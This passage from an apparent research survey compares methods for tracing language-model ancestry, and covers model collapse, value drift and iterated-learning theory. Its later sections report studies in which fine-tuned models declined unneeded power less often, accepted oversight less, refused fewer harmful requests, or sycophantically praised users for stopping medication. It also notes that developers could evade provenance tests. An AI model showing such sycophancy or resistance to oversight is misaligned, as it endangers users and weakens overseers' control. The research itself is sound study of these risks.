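This is good evidence that shared mistakes reveal descent better than general agreement does. By contrast, a method that gave extra weight to telling errors did poorly on the Helsinki manuscripts. One likely reason is that the Oxford researchers could measure how easily a mistake arises independently by asking an unrelated model, whereas manuscript scholars usually have to judge this themselves. However, one unrelated model is a small sample, and how often unrelated models make the same mistakes is a separate question.

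The best competing method detected only 19.4% of related pairs, partly because many suspect models received their questions in a chat format that the pretrained sources had not used. When every model received plain text, another method, Model Provenance Testing, had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), but Stemma still detected more pairs at a 1% false alarm rate (89.8% against 81.6%).

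Stemma's results don't show that it can identify a teacher. Six of the seven families include a "distilled" model, but each is grouped by the weights it started from. DeepSeek-R1's students, for example, would count as relatives of Qwen or Llama. The score doesn't show which model came from which, since a base model counts as related to its instruction-tuned child even when the child is treated as the source. The method also assumes nobody is trying to evade it. A developer who knew the questions came from MMLU could alter a model's answers to that test.

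### Several candidates, several ancestors

A false-alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable when there is one suspected source. In a search through 1,000 unrelated sources, it would produce about ten false matches.

Model Provenance Testing tests a single pair of models by checking how often they predict the same next token and whether they agree more than models known to be unrelated. Stanton and colleagues used the same kind of control when they compared students with an unrelated teacher. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to many candidates at once and can identify several ancestors or none.

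Their procedure measures each candidate's average distance from the target model over many prompts and finds the candidate that is closest relative to the others. It then shuffles the distances among the candidates, prompt by prompt, and recalculates the result 1,000 times. If the real closest candidate stands out more than nearly all the shuffled ones, it joins the set of likely ancestors and leaves the pool. The procedure repeats until no remaining candidate stands out. If $\mathcal M^*$ is the true set of ancestors and $\hat{\mathcal M}$ the estimated one, Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows,

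$$\Pr(\mathcal M^*\subseteq\hat{\mathcal M})\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the investigator will accept. They tested this on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, and $\alpha$ at 5%, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

The guarantee limits missed ancestors but not false ones, and false ones matter more to a developer accused of copying. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the procedure finds exactly the right set if every true ancestor resembles the target more than any unrelated model does. The models trained on the same data in *TokenPrint* show how that condition could fail. The set also has no order, so it doesn't distinguish a parent from a grandparent, or a chain of fine-tuning from a merger of two models.

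### Finding the direction of descent

Unlike distances, which are the same in both directions, log-likelihoods can show which of two models is the parent. Some services let a user submit a question together with an answer and return the log-probability the model gives to each token of that answer. In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues used these values to recover directed trees with a method called TRACE-Edge.

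Fine-tuning raises a model's log-likelihood on its training examples. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it should keep most of that rise and add one of its own. For a possible parent $f$, a possible child $m$ and a task $\tau$, let

$$\delta_\tau(f\to m)=\text{average of }\big(S_m-S_f\big)\text{ over examples of task }\tau$$

where $S$ is a model's average log-likelihood per token. If $f$ is the true parent, one task should show a large gain and the others almost no change. If $f$ is a more distant ancestor, two or more tasks show gains. If $f$ is a descendant, at least one task shows a loss, and if the two are on different branches, there are both gains and losses. The score for the edge from $f$ to $m$ is therefore the largest gain minus the next most important change:

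$$s(f\to m)=\delta_{(1)}-\max\big(\delta_{(2)},\,|\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

Here $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two highest values and $\delta_{\min}$ is the lowest. Take a base model R, a child P fine-tuned on mathematics, and P's child C, fine-tuned on translation. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Proposed edge | Change in mathematics | Change in translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
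| R to P | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| P to C | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| R to C | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| C to P | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A standard algorithm then finds the directed tree with the highest total score. The true chain from R to P to C scores 1.0, and a tree with both P and C as children of R scores 0.8.

The base model serves as the reference text does in the study of manuscripts, and gains over it count as innovations. A simpler variant, TRACE-Set, is even closer to the manuscript rule that a copy has its source's errors plus its own. It lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the base, then looks for a parent whose list is the same except for one missing task.

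Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks. Most trees had seven models, so a random guess would find a model's parent about 17% of the time. Given the original training examples and the root, TRACE-Edge found the right parent 74.0% of the time and TRACE-Set 83.7%. A tree based on how often models' top predictions differed had the right parent 62.0% of the time when the researchers supplied its root.

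With new examples of the same tasks, TRACE-Edge fell to 55.8% and TRACE-Set to 50.0%, compared with 50.7% for the tree based on top predictions. On the trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge scored 23.3%, below the 33.3% from calling every model a child of the root. Most of the inherited signal had disappeared, as models showed a gain on their ancestors' tasks in 22 of 24 cases with the original examples but in only 46% with new ones. Children seem to inherit familiarity with particular training examples much more reliably than general skill at a task.

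The investigator also needs to know the full list of tasks and have every intermediate model in the sample. Each model must come from one parent by fine-tuning on one task, which rules out merged models. Few manuscript traditions would meet these conditions, because so many copies are lost.

### Comparing the weights

Neighbouring models are much easier to find with access to the weights. A method that joined models by the distance between their weights found every true link in all of Ogawa and colleagues' trees, but it did not show which model in each pair was the parent.

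*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes MoTHer, a method that adds the direction of descent. It combines a table of weight distances with a table of which model in each pair is likely to be older. According to Ogawa and colleagues, the age estimates are based on the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values they contain. An algorithm then finds the directed tree with the smallest total distance. If the models may belong to several families, MoTHer first sorts them into clusters to avoid joining unrelated models in one tree. Quentin also left the direction until last, but manuscripts have no obvious equivalent to the extreme values in a model's weights.

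MoTHer works only on models of the same shape. Comparing weights position by position can also mislead, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weight matrices but not its outputs. Ritch's method, Spanner, removes both limits. It combines the weight matrices within each layer in ways that cancel out such reordering, then expresses the result as relations between tokens that all the models' vocabularies contain. Each layer becomes a direction in a very large space, and a model's layers together span part of that space. The distance between models A and B is an angle:

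$$D=\arccos\frac{\langle P_A,P_B\rangle}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}$$

The numerator measures how much the two spans overlap, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their dimensions. Identical models have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones have a distance close to $\pi/2$ (about 1.571), a right angle. If a developer deletes 4 of a model's 28 layers, the remaining 24 overlap completely with the original. The cosine is then $24/\sqrt{28\times24}$, or 0.926, which gives a distance of 0.388, the same value Ritch measured.

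The squared distance also tracks the amount of training between models. For saved versions of one Pythia model, the squared distance to the final version was almost proportional to the remaining training, measured as the sum of the learning rates still to come. But distance levels off after enough training, and a common origin is then barely visible in the weights. Two runs of that model began from the same weights and used nearly the same data, and the distance between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end.

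Ritch tested whether Spanner could distinguish 83 documented parent–child pairs from pairs of models made by different laboratories. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Spanner found 82 of the 83 (99%), while PhyloLM found 66%. The pair Spanner missed was Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by removing parts of the larger model (pruning) and then training what remained by distillation. Spanner measured a distance of 1.565 radians between the two, almost a right angle.

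### How tree-like are the distances?

Neighbour joining produces a tree from any set of distances, so a tree-shaped result doesn't show that the history was a tree. The four-point test checks this. Four models can form two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. On a perfect tree, the two largest sums are equal. The test therefore calculates

$$\delta=\frac{\text{largest}-\text{middle}}{\text{largest}-\text{smallest}}$$

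Sums of 10, 10 and 6 give a score of 0, which means a perfect fit to a tree, while sums of 10, 8 and 6 give 0.5. Within documented lineages, the score averaged 0.032 for Spanner's weight distances and 0.266 for PhyloLM's output distances, so the weight distances fit a tree very well and the output distances fit much less well.

Across different lineages, Spanner's figure rose to 0.266, which is probably weak evidence about the models' real history. Nearly all distances between unrelated models are close to a right angle, so the three sums are almost equal and small errors determine the result. Separately pretrained models also have no common ancestor in their weights that a tree could show.

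Ritch also counted how many families each method recovered, where a family is a model with all its documented descendants. Neighbour joining recovered 35 of 49 from Spanner's distances and 20 from PhyloLM's. NeighborNet, which can keep conflicting groupings, recovered 40 from Spanner's distances and 19 from PhyloLM's.

### Checking the family records

Spanner is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters would take about 17 hours and cost $30, not counting downloads. In a trial on Hugging Face, he checked 101 parent labels and found two models that were orthogonal to their listed parents.

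One of these, Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, has about half as many parameters as its listed parent. If its makers pruned the parent and then trained the smaller model for a long time, the listed parent could be correct and Spanner could have failed to detect the relationship, as it did with Llama-3.2-1B.

Other labels seem to name a relative instead of the parent. Eight models from one project listed the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their distance from it was 0.287, compared with at most 0.004 from the base version. Ritch does not call these labels wrong, but a gap that large is hard to explain if they are right.

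Mistakes of this kind also enter the benchmarks researchers use to judge their methods. One benchmark lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of a reasoning model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, but the model's page lists DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Spanner's distance of 1.567 between the model and its supposed parent counted as an error, though Ritch believes the label is wrong. Manuscript scholars face the same difficulty when they check a computed stemma against an editor's opinion.

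### When weights and outputs disagree

Ritch also ran Spanner and PhyloLM on the same kinds of relationship. The two scales differ, so the median distances below are comparable only within a column:

| Relationship | Spanner | PhyloLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and its parents | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Distilled student and its base | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.57 | 0.99 |
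| The student's base and the teacher | 1.57 | 0.80 |
| Pruned, then distilled | 1.57 | 0.44 |
| Independent, same laboratory | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Independent, different laboratories | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Spanner measures the same distance between a student and its teacher as between two unrelated models, because training on a model's outputs does not pass on its weights. Better methods of comparing weights cannot change this.

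A small PhyloLM distance between models' outputs is a reason to suspect that the models are related, but it doesn't show how. Distances are small for fine-tuned models, which inherit weights, and for the pruned and distilled Llama models, which inherit weights and are also trained on another model's outputs. They are also somewhat small for independent models from one laboratory, which may have only similar data and methods in common.

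It is also unclear whether PhyloLM can detect distillation at all. The students' distance from their teachers was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the students' base models. With only seven cases and very wide uncertainty ranges, the difference means little, but there is no sign that training on a teacher's outputs brought the students closer to their teachers. PhyloLM compares the first four characters of short continuations, which may miss what a student learns from long worked solutions, so finding a student's teacher calls for other methods.

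The pruned Llama models show why it helps to compare both weights and outputs. Spanner failed to detect their connection, but PhyloLM placed them closer together than independent models from the same laboratory typically are. When two models are close in both weights and outputs, inherited weights are by far the best explanation. Similarity in outputs alone could come from distillation, shared data or a weight connection that later training has hidden.

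### Models with more than one parent

A developer can merge two models into a third by averaging their weights. This is the clearest case of mixed ancestry, and Ritch concludes from it that "LLM lineages are not trees". MoTHer and TRACE-Edge can produce only trees, so they must leave out an ancestor of any merged model.

Spanner's distances may still contain a trace of the merger. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B are about 0.29 apart, and an equal mixture of the two is about 0.145 from each. If the mixture were an ordinary intermediate stage in training, the squares of the two shorter distances should add up to roughly the square of the longer one, because separate changes to the weights are nearly at right angles. Here they add up to only half of it. A model that is unusually close to two others could therefore be a merger of them. Ritch did not test this as a way of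 finding mergers, and it would not reveal a parent that contributed only outputs.

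## One family of models measured three ways

An invented family of six models allows a direct comparison of collapse measures, fidelity measures and shared errors, because its true history is known. Each model answers the same twenty questions, and any two models that miss the same question give the same wrong answer.

| Model | Teacher | Questions missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None in this family | 1, 2 | 0.90 |
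| B | A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.85 |
| C | A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.80 |
| D | B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.80 |
| E | B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 |
| F | Unrelated to the others | 1, 7 | 0.90 |

### Accuracy

Accuracy falls from 0.90 for A to 0.80 for C, D and E, so someone studying collapse would be right to conclude that the lineage is getting worse. But C, D and E have the same score even though C is one generation from A, D is two, and E had two teachers. F scores as well as A but is unrelated to it.

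Testing rare material separately would make the loss easier to see. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, a model's expected error over all real data, from tail risk, its expected error on rare cases. Suppose questions 3 to 6 cover rare topics. A gets all four right, B gets three, and C, D and E still tie, with two each. Accuracy on rare topics falls from 100% to 50%, while all five models stay at 87.5% on the other sixteen questions.

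Two measures of collapse can also give different results for the same chain. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained chains of very simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations, perplexity had risen by the same factor, 1.3, in chains that kept all earlier data and in chains where half of each training set was fresh human text. But the chains that kept earlier data still had all the rare words in their training text, while those given fresh text had 86%. In chains with no fresh text, a filter that favoured rare words raised the share kept from 20% to 56%, but perplexity rose 12.3-fold instead of 7.7-fold.

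Further training can change a model whatever the data, so a fall in any of these scores needs to be compared with a control. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) compared a chain in which each generation trained on the previous one's answers with a control chain in which every generation trained on the original human answers. Over four generations of the first chain, the answers matched the diseases and chemicals in the reference answers less closely, and the source text supported them less often.

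### Agreement

A and its student C give the same answer to 18 of the 20 questions, an agreement of 0.90. A also agrees with F, an unrelated model, on 18. Agreement with A therefore does not distinguish a student from an unrelated model, or show which of A and C taught the other.

As with any two accurate models, most of this agreement consists of right answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes a correction called error consistency:

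$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For A and C, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$, so $\kappa$ is 0.62. For A and F, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82 and $\kappa$ is 0.44.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ignore the questions that both models get right. Of the rest, they count how many times both models give the same wrong answer. The last column below gives this count before any correction for chance:

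| Pair | True relationship | Agreement | Error consistency | Errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Teacher and student | 0.90 | 0.62 | 2 of 4 |
| A and F | None | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1 of 3 |
| C and D | A's student and A's "grandstudent" | 0.80 | 0.38 | 2 of 6 |
| C and E | Teacher and student | 0.90 | 0.69 | 3 of 5 |
| D and E | Both students of B | 0.90 | 0.69 | 3 of 5 |

Both corrections separate A's student from the unrelated model. But error consistency is higher for A and F, which are unrelated, than for C and D, which both descend from A, and the last column gives both pairs the same ratio. By every measure, E is as close to D as to its teacher C. E shares errors 1, 2 and 4 with C, and errors 1, 2 and 3 with D, but a single number for each pair doesn't show which errors are shared.

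Tieman and Markou correct for chance, using how often other models give the same wrong answer to a question. In a family like this one, the correction would be too strong. The other models available for judging A and F are B, C, D and E, which agree with one another largely because they inherited the same mistakes.

Plain agreement works better when an investigator starts from C and must choose between two candidate teachers. C agrees with A on 18 questions and with F, which is as accurate as A, on 16. With only twenty questions, though, a difference of two is weak evidence.

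### Shared errors

Error 2 occurs in A and all its descendants but not in F. Error 3 occurs only in B and its students D and E, and error 4 only in C and E. Errors 5, 6 and 7 each occur in one model, so they can't be used to group the models, and neither can the thirteen questions that every model gets right.

The families BDE and CE share E, but neither contains the other, so no tree can include both. One question supports each family, so Jurczak's method would find two equally good trees, one with E beside B and D and one with E beside C. E in fact had two teachers, and the conflict is evidence of this.

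C and E could also have made error 4 independently, just as F made error 1 independently of A. If we treated error 1 as inherited, it would put all six models in one family. The answers alone don't show that error 1 is a coincidence and error 4 is inherited. Such coincidences are common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) puts false agreement at 8.9% between model families and at 8.4 to 9.8% within them, depending on the method.

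*Stemma* screens out such errors by discarding those that an unrelated model also makes. With F as the unrelated model, error 1 drops out and errors 2, 3 and 4 remain. But the investigator has to know beforehand that F is unrelated. If F were really another student of A, the screen would discard the only evidence of that relationship. Pooling several unrelated models makes the result depend less on any one of them, though the gain in *Stemma*'s tests was small. Using three instead of one raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate from 87.8% to 89.8%.

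Error 5 can mislead in a different way. C makes it and E does not. If we treated it as a separative error, one that no copyist could repair, we would wrongly conclude that E does not descend from C. E may have learned the right answer from B, or could already give it before being trained on either model's outputs. A student model often has other sources for a fact, so very few of a teacher's errors can rule out descent.

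We would have better evidence of E's two parents if someone had made E by averaging the weights of B and C. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) samples the same positions in every model's weights. A merged model's sample is the same weighted average of its parents' samples, so one can calculate how much each parent contributed. E learned from outputs instead, so its weights contain no such average.

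The invented family is also tidier than real ones, because its students keep nearly all their teachers' errors. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, had a large model, Kimi K3, explain 40,000 chemical reactions, and trained a small Qwen model on the explanations. For several kinds of reaction, most test questions left out the chemical that drives the change, and Kimi K3 typically answered that nothing would happen. The student scored much higher than Kimi K3 on these kinds of reaction. Kimi K3 was given the correct product when it wrote the explanations, so the training text didn't contain this mistake.

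The student's style did become more like that of its teacher, Kimi K3. Before training, the small model reconsidered its reasoning, with phrases like "wait", in every solution. After training, it did so in 13%, compared with 11% of Kimi K3's explanations. Its style was a better clue to its teacher than its mistakes on those reactions.

### What each approach needs

All three approaches start from the same 120 answers. Accuracy reduces them to six numbers, one for each model, and agreement reduces them to fifteen, one for each pair of models. Comparing errors preserves which model gave which answer, but that extra detail is useful only if the errors are good evidence of descent.

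| | Collapse measures | Fidelity measures | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed | Each model's accuracy, perplexity or variety | How closely two models' outputs match | Which mistakes each model makes |
| What is assumed | The test represents the original data | Agreement above a suitable baseline comes from copying | The mistakes are hard to make twice, and students keep some of them |
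| What it detects | A lineage getting worse | How much a student copied from a known teacher | Groups of relatives, and sometimes a second teacher |
| How it fails | Different losses give the same score | Strangers agree because both are right or had similar data | Strangers make the same mistake, or students lose inherited ones |

### Known answers give the tree a root

Question 3 separates B, D and E from A, C and F, but without an answer key, either group could be the one that changed. A factual question usually has a known answer, which can stand in for the original reading that manuscript editors have to judge for themselves. B, D and E then form a family because they share the same wrong answer, whereas sharing the correct answer doesn't make A, C and F a family.

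The key also gives some evidence about direction. A's errors are all among B's, and B's are all among D's, which suggests the order A, B, D. The same pattern would appear if D had taught B and B had corrected one of D's mistakes, so the inference assumes that students add more errors than they remove. They may not, as the chemistry student shows. The direction matters in practice because, as Ogawa and colleagues note, fine-tuning spreads a parent's vulnerabilities to its child, and never the other way.

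Facts also change, and then the current answer is no longer the oldest one. Le's model of a chain includes this. Let $q_t$ be the share of facts that generation $t$ has right, and $z_t$ the share for which it gives an answer that used to be right. Then

$$q_{t+1}=\phi+(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t,\qquad z_{t+1}=(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(u\,q_t+z_t)$$

where $\phi$ is the chance that fresh data supply a fact, $\sigma$ is the chance that copying preserves it, and $u$ is the share of facts that change in each generation. Take $\phi=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.9$. If nothing changes, the chain settles at 81% right. If 5% of facts change each generation, it settles at 75% right and 6% outdated, so about a quarter of its failures are old truths.

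Le tested this on small language models with 2,000 fictional facts. As the rate of change rose, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common. The equations predicted both to within 0.03 on average for all but the most frequent facts. Models that inherited their predecessors' weights carried more outdated facts than models that started from scratch.

A shared outdated answer is weak evidence that models are related. If the fact in question 2 changed after A was trained, "error" 2 may only mean that A and its descendants have old information, as any other model trained around the same time would. In a manuscript scholar's terms, the outdated answer is the original reading and the current one is the innovation. An investigator can avoid this problem by leaving out questions whose answers have changed.

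### Values need a reference model

Some questions have no answer key. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, contrast "What is the current immigration rate?" with "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" For questions like the second, they estimate the probabilities that a model's answer on a topic will express support, opposition or neutrality. Value drift is the change in these probabilities between two saved versions of the model, so the earlier version serves as the reference.

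Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Fine-tuning on another dataset, Alpaca, raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. They think the neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, training on WildChat moved the student far from its starting point and closer to its teacher, and whether that counts as drift depends on which of the two it is compared with.

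The choice of reference model can also change which models appear related. Suppose a twenty-first question asks for an opinion on some policy, and B, D and E support it in 60% of their answers while A, C and F support it in 50%. If A is the reference, B, D and E have shifted by ten percentage points and look like a family. If the reference is a model that supports the policy 60% of the time, A, C and F have shifted instead and look like a family, even though F is unrelated to the others. The factual questions suggest that A came before B, D and E, which supports using A as the reference.

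Even then, B started from its own base model, not from A, and learned from A's outputs. If that base already supported the policy 60% of the time, B never shifted and only failed to copy A. Measuring what distillation did to B requires comparing B with its own base. Separating the effect of A's opinions from the effect of training in general also requires a control.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built such a control. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and another on correct advice about the same questions, and took the second as the main reference. He had to decide himself which answers counted as aligned, but the drift is the difference between two models' rates. His published rates allow a comparison of the two possible references:

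| Aligned behaviour | Unmodified model | Correct advice | Harmful advice | Drift from unmodified | Drift from correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines unneeded resources or power | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | −11.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Accepts oversight | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% | −5.6 | −2.7 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% | −24.8 | −16.3 |

For the first behaviour, the choice hardly matters. For refusals, a third of the apparent drift also occurred in the model trained on correct advice, though with only 35 questions that third is within the noise. Kaplan measured the noise by sampling each model twice and comparing the two samples. On the first behaviour, two samples of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points.

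The control also has to run under the same settings as the model it is compared with. When Kaplan let the models reason before answering, a copy trained on 75% harmful advice declined unneeded resources or power about as often as the control. With reasoning off for both, the copy declined them 30 percentage points less often than the control.

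## Do value shifts fade, hold or grow over generations?

Experiments have shown that an unintended trait, such as a tendency to flatter, can fade, hold steady or grow as later models learn from earlier models' outputs. When each student only imitates its teacher, the trait usually fades or holds steady. It grows most reliably when training keeps favouring outputs that show the trait and each round starts from the previous round's weights.

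### Chains that return to the learner's prior

Cognitive scientists worked out the basic theory before large language models existed. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how a language changes through iterated learning, in which each generation learns it from the one before. Each learner in their model starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It updates these probabilities on data from its predecessor using Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior. It then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

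Griffiths and Kalish proved that such a chain eventually forgets its starting point. After enough generations, the chance that a learner holds a hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose one learner already holds each hypothesis $h$ with its prior probability $P(h)$, so that it produces data $d$ with overall probability $P(d)$. The next learner then holds $h$ with probability

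$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h)$$

Once one generation's hypotheses follow the prior distribution, the next generation's therefore do too. As long as learners can sometimes move from any hypothesis to any other, every chain eventually reaches that distribution. The prior influences learning at every step, whereas the first teacher's data enter the chain only once.

In a small example, there are two possible beliefs, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.2. A teacher passes on a single clue, which points to the teacher's own belief 90% of the time. After a clue that points to A, the student's posterior for A is

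$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69$$

After a clue that points to B, it is about 0.03. A student whose teacher holds A therefore adopts A with probability $0.9\times0.69+0.1\times0.03$, or about 0.63. If the teacher holds B, the probability is 0.09. Writing $p_t$ for the chance that generation $t$ holds A, this gives

$$p_t=0.2+(p_0-0.2)\times0.532^{\,t}$$

If the first teacher is certain of A, the probability of A falls from 1 to 0.63, then 0.43, then 0.32, and tends to 0.20. If the first teacher is certain of B, the probability of A rises from 0 to 0.09, then 0.14, and also tends to 0.20. The same process can therefore produce fading or growth, depending on whether the chain starts above or below the prior.

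More data do not change where the chain ends, but they greatly change how long it takes. These are the probabilities of A when the first teacher is certain of it:

| Clues per generation | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

A language model trains on thousands of examples or more. If they were all as informative as these clues, no realistic chain would be long enough to return to the prior. The theorem predicts the direction of drift, but its speed has to be measured in experiments.

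### Learners that pick the likeliest belief

The outcome changes if students always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, a student that receives a clue for A now always adopts A, because 0.69 is more than 0.5. Every student therefore follows its clue, and the chain settles at 50% A, well above the prior. If clues are right only 75% of the time, a clue for A raises A's probability only to 0.43, so every student adopts B and A disappears in one generation. Griffiths and Kalish found the same dependence on noise in their two-language case, where many different priors led to the same result.

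Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this version of the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They argue that a chain of such learners concentrates on one hypothesis, at a peak of the prior, so a slight initial preference can become total. Filtering out unsuitable hypotheses between generations can change which hypothesis the chain concentrates on. Their result seems to hold only under further conditions, since the chain with 90% reliable clues never settles on a single belief.

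It is unclear which version describes language models better. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual training of neural networks as a search for the most likely hypothesis. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on the sampling version. It has a model learn repeatedly from its own earlier answers in the prompt, and treats the answers after a long enough chain as a sample from the model's prior. But it cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

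Retelling experiments show that a model's biases can shape a chain even without training. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used a method from research on human storytelling, in which each participant retells the previous one's version. As with people, some kinds of content survived better than others. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the drift comes from biases it already had.

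### Seven traits and three kinds of training

The broadest test of whether traits grow is Roe, Sanderson and colleagues' *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits: a mystical tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. They then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. They used Qwen and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

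Another model, GPT-4o-mini, used the answers to 12 questions to score each trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplifying if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the first model with the trait.

In the first kind of training, models imitated chat answers, and every cycle restarted from the original model. Growth was rare and depended on small details. The lucky trait grew with 24 examples in the initial training set and 30 or 40 in each later one, but it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when the initial set had 26. Larger training sets mostly kept traits steady, in some runs for 20 cycles.

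The second kind used free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for training on web pages. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

Growth under imitation was also hard to repeat. Roe and colleagues reran several amplifying chat set-ups with new random seeds. When they kept the same first model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified the trait, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they retrained the first model too, only 1 of 170 did, partly because the trait was hard to implant. For hopelessness, two extra examples could raise the first model's score from just past 5% to past 40%, so many retrained first models barely had the trait.

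When a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse. One model with an almost perfect score for luckiness answered mostly in emojis, and models that became more hopeless repeated apologies. Sycophancy was the exception. Some models that became more sycophantic stayed fluent while they praised users for stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, so a drop in quality is an unreliable sign that a trait is growing.

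### Growth under repeated preference training

The third kind of training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. For a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model at the start of the cycle, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages large changes. A student trained to imitate its teacher reaches its lowest loss when it matches the teacher. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so training can push a student past its teacher.

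Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to represent users who consistently prefer the latest version. When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, the lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, but misalignment barely changed. The judge still rated many of these models coherent, though their sentences became much shorter.

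The growth nearly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model. The only exceptions were runs with a large dataset and a learning rate that stayed high throughout training, and in those runs the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

However, continued training without restarts produced reliable growth only when it also favoured one set of answers over another. Roe and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting it and found no amplification. When models imitated chat answers, hopelessness sometimes grew, but about as often with restarts as without.

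A simplified calculation reproduces the main pattern. Let $g$ be how far a trait exceeds its level in the original model. Suppose a round of preference training moves the model by $k$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which here is $g$. If training continues from the newest weights, this shift adds to the existing one. After a restart, it is the whole of the new model's shift. An imitating student that restarts recovers a share $c$ of its teacher's shift, while a model that continues training on a faithful sample of its own outputs already matches them on average. With $k=0.5$ and $c=0.9$, the results are:

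| Training | Each round multiplies $g$ by | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with restarts | $c$ | 0.59 times the initial shift |
| Imitation without restarts | about 1 | about the same |
| Preference training with restarts | $k$ | 0.03 times |
| Preference training without restarts | $1+k$ | 7.6 times |

With restarts, preference training amplifies a trait only if $k$ is above 1, meaning that one round produces a shift larger than the previous generation's. This fits the finding that only unusually heavy training produced any growth. The calculation does not explain why that growth stopped so soon, and real scores cannot rise without limit.

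Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading developer that starts each new model from its predecessor's weights. This kind of growth is more likely in updates to a deployed chatbot, because developers may keep adjusting the same weights to users' ratings. Roe and colleagues regard sycophancy as a natural candidate, since users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. They suggest limiting the number of preference-training rounds between restarts. Their experiments used small datasets and single-turn questions, so growth rates may differ in commercial training.

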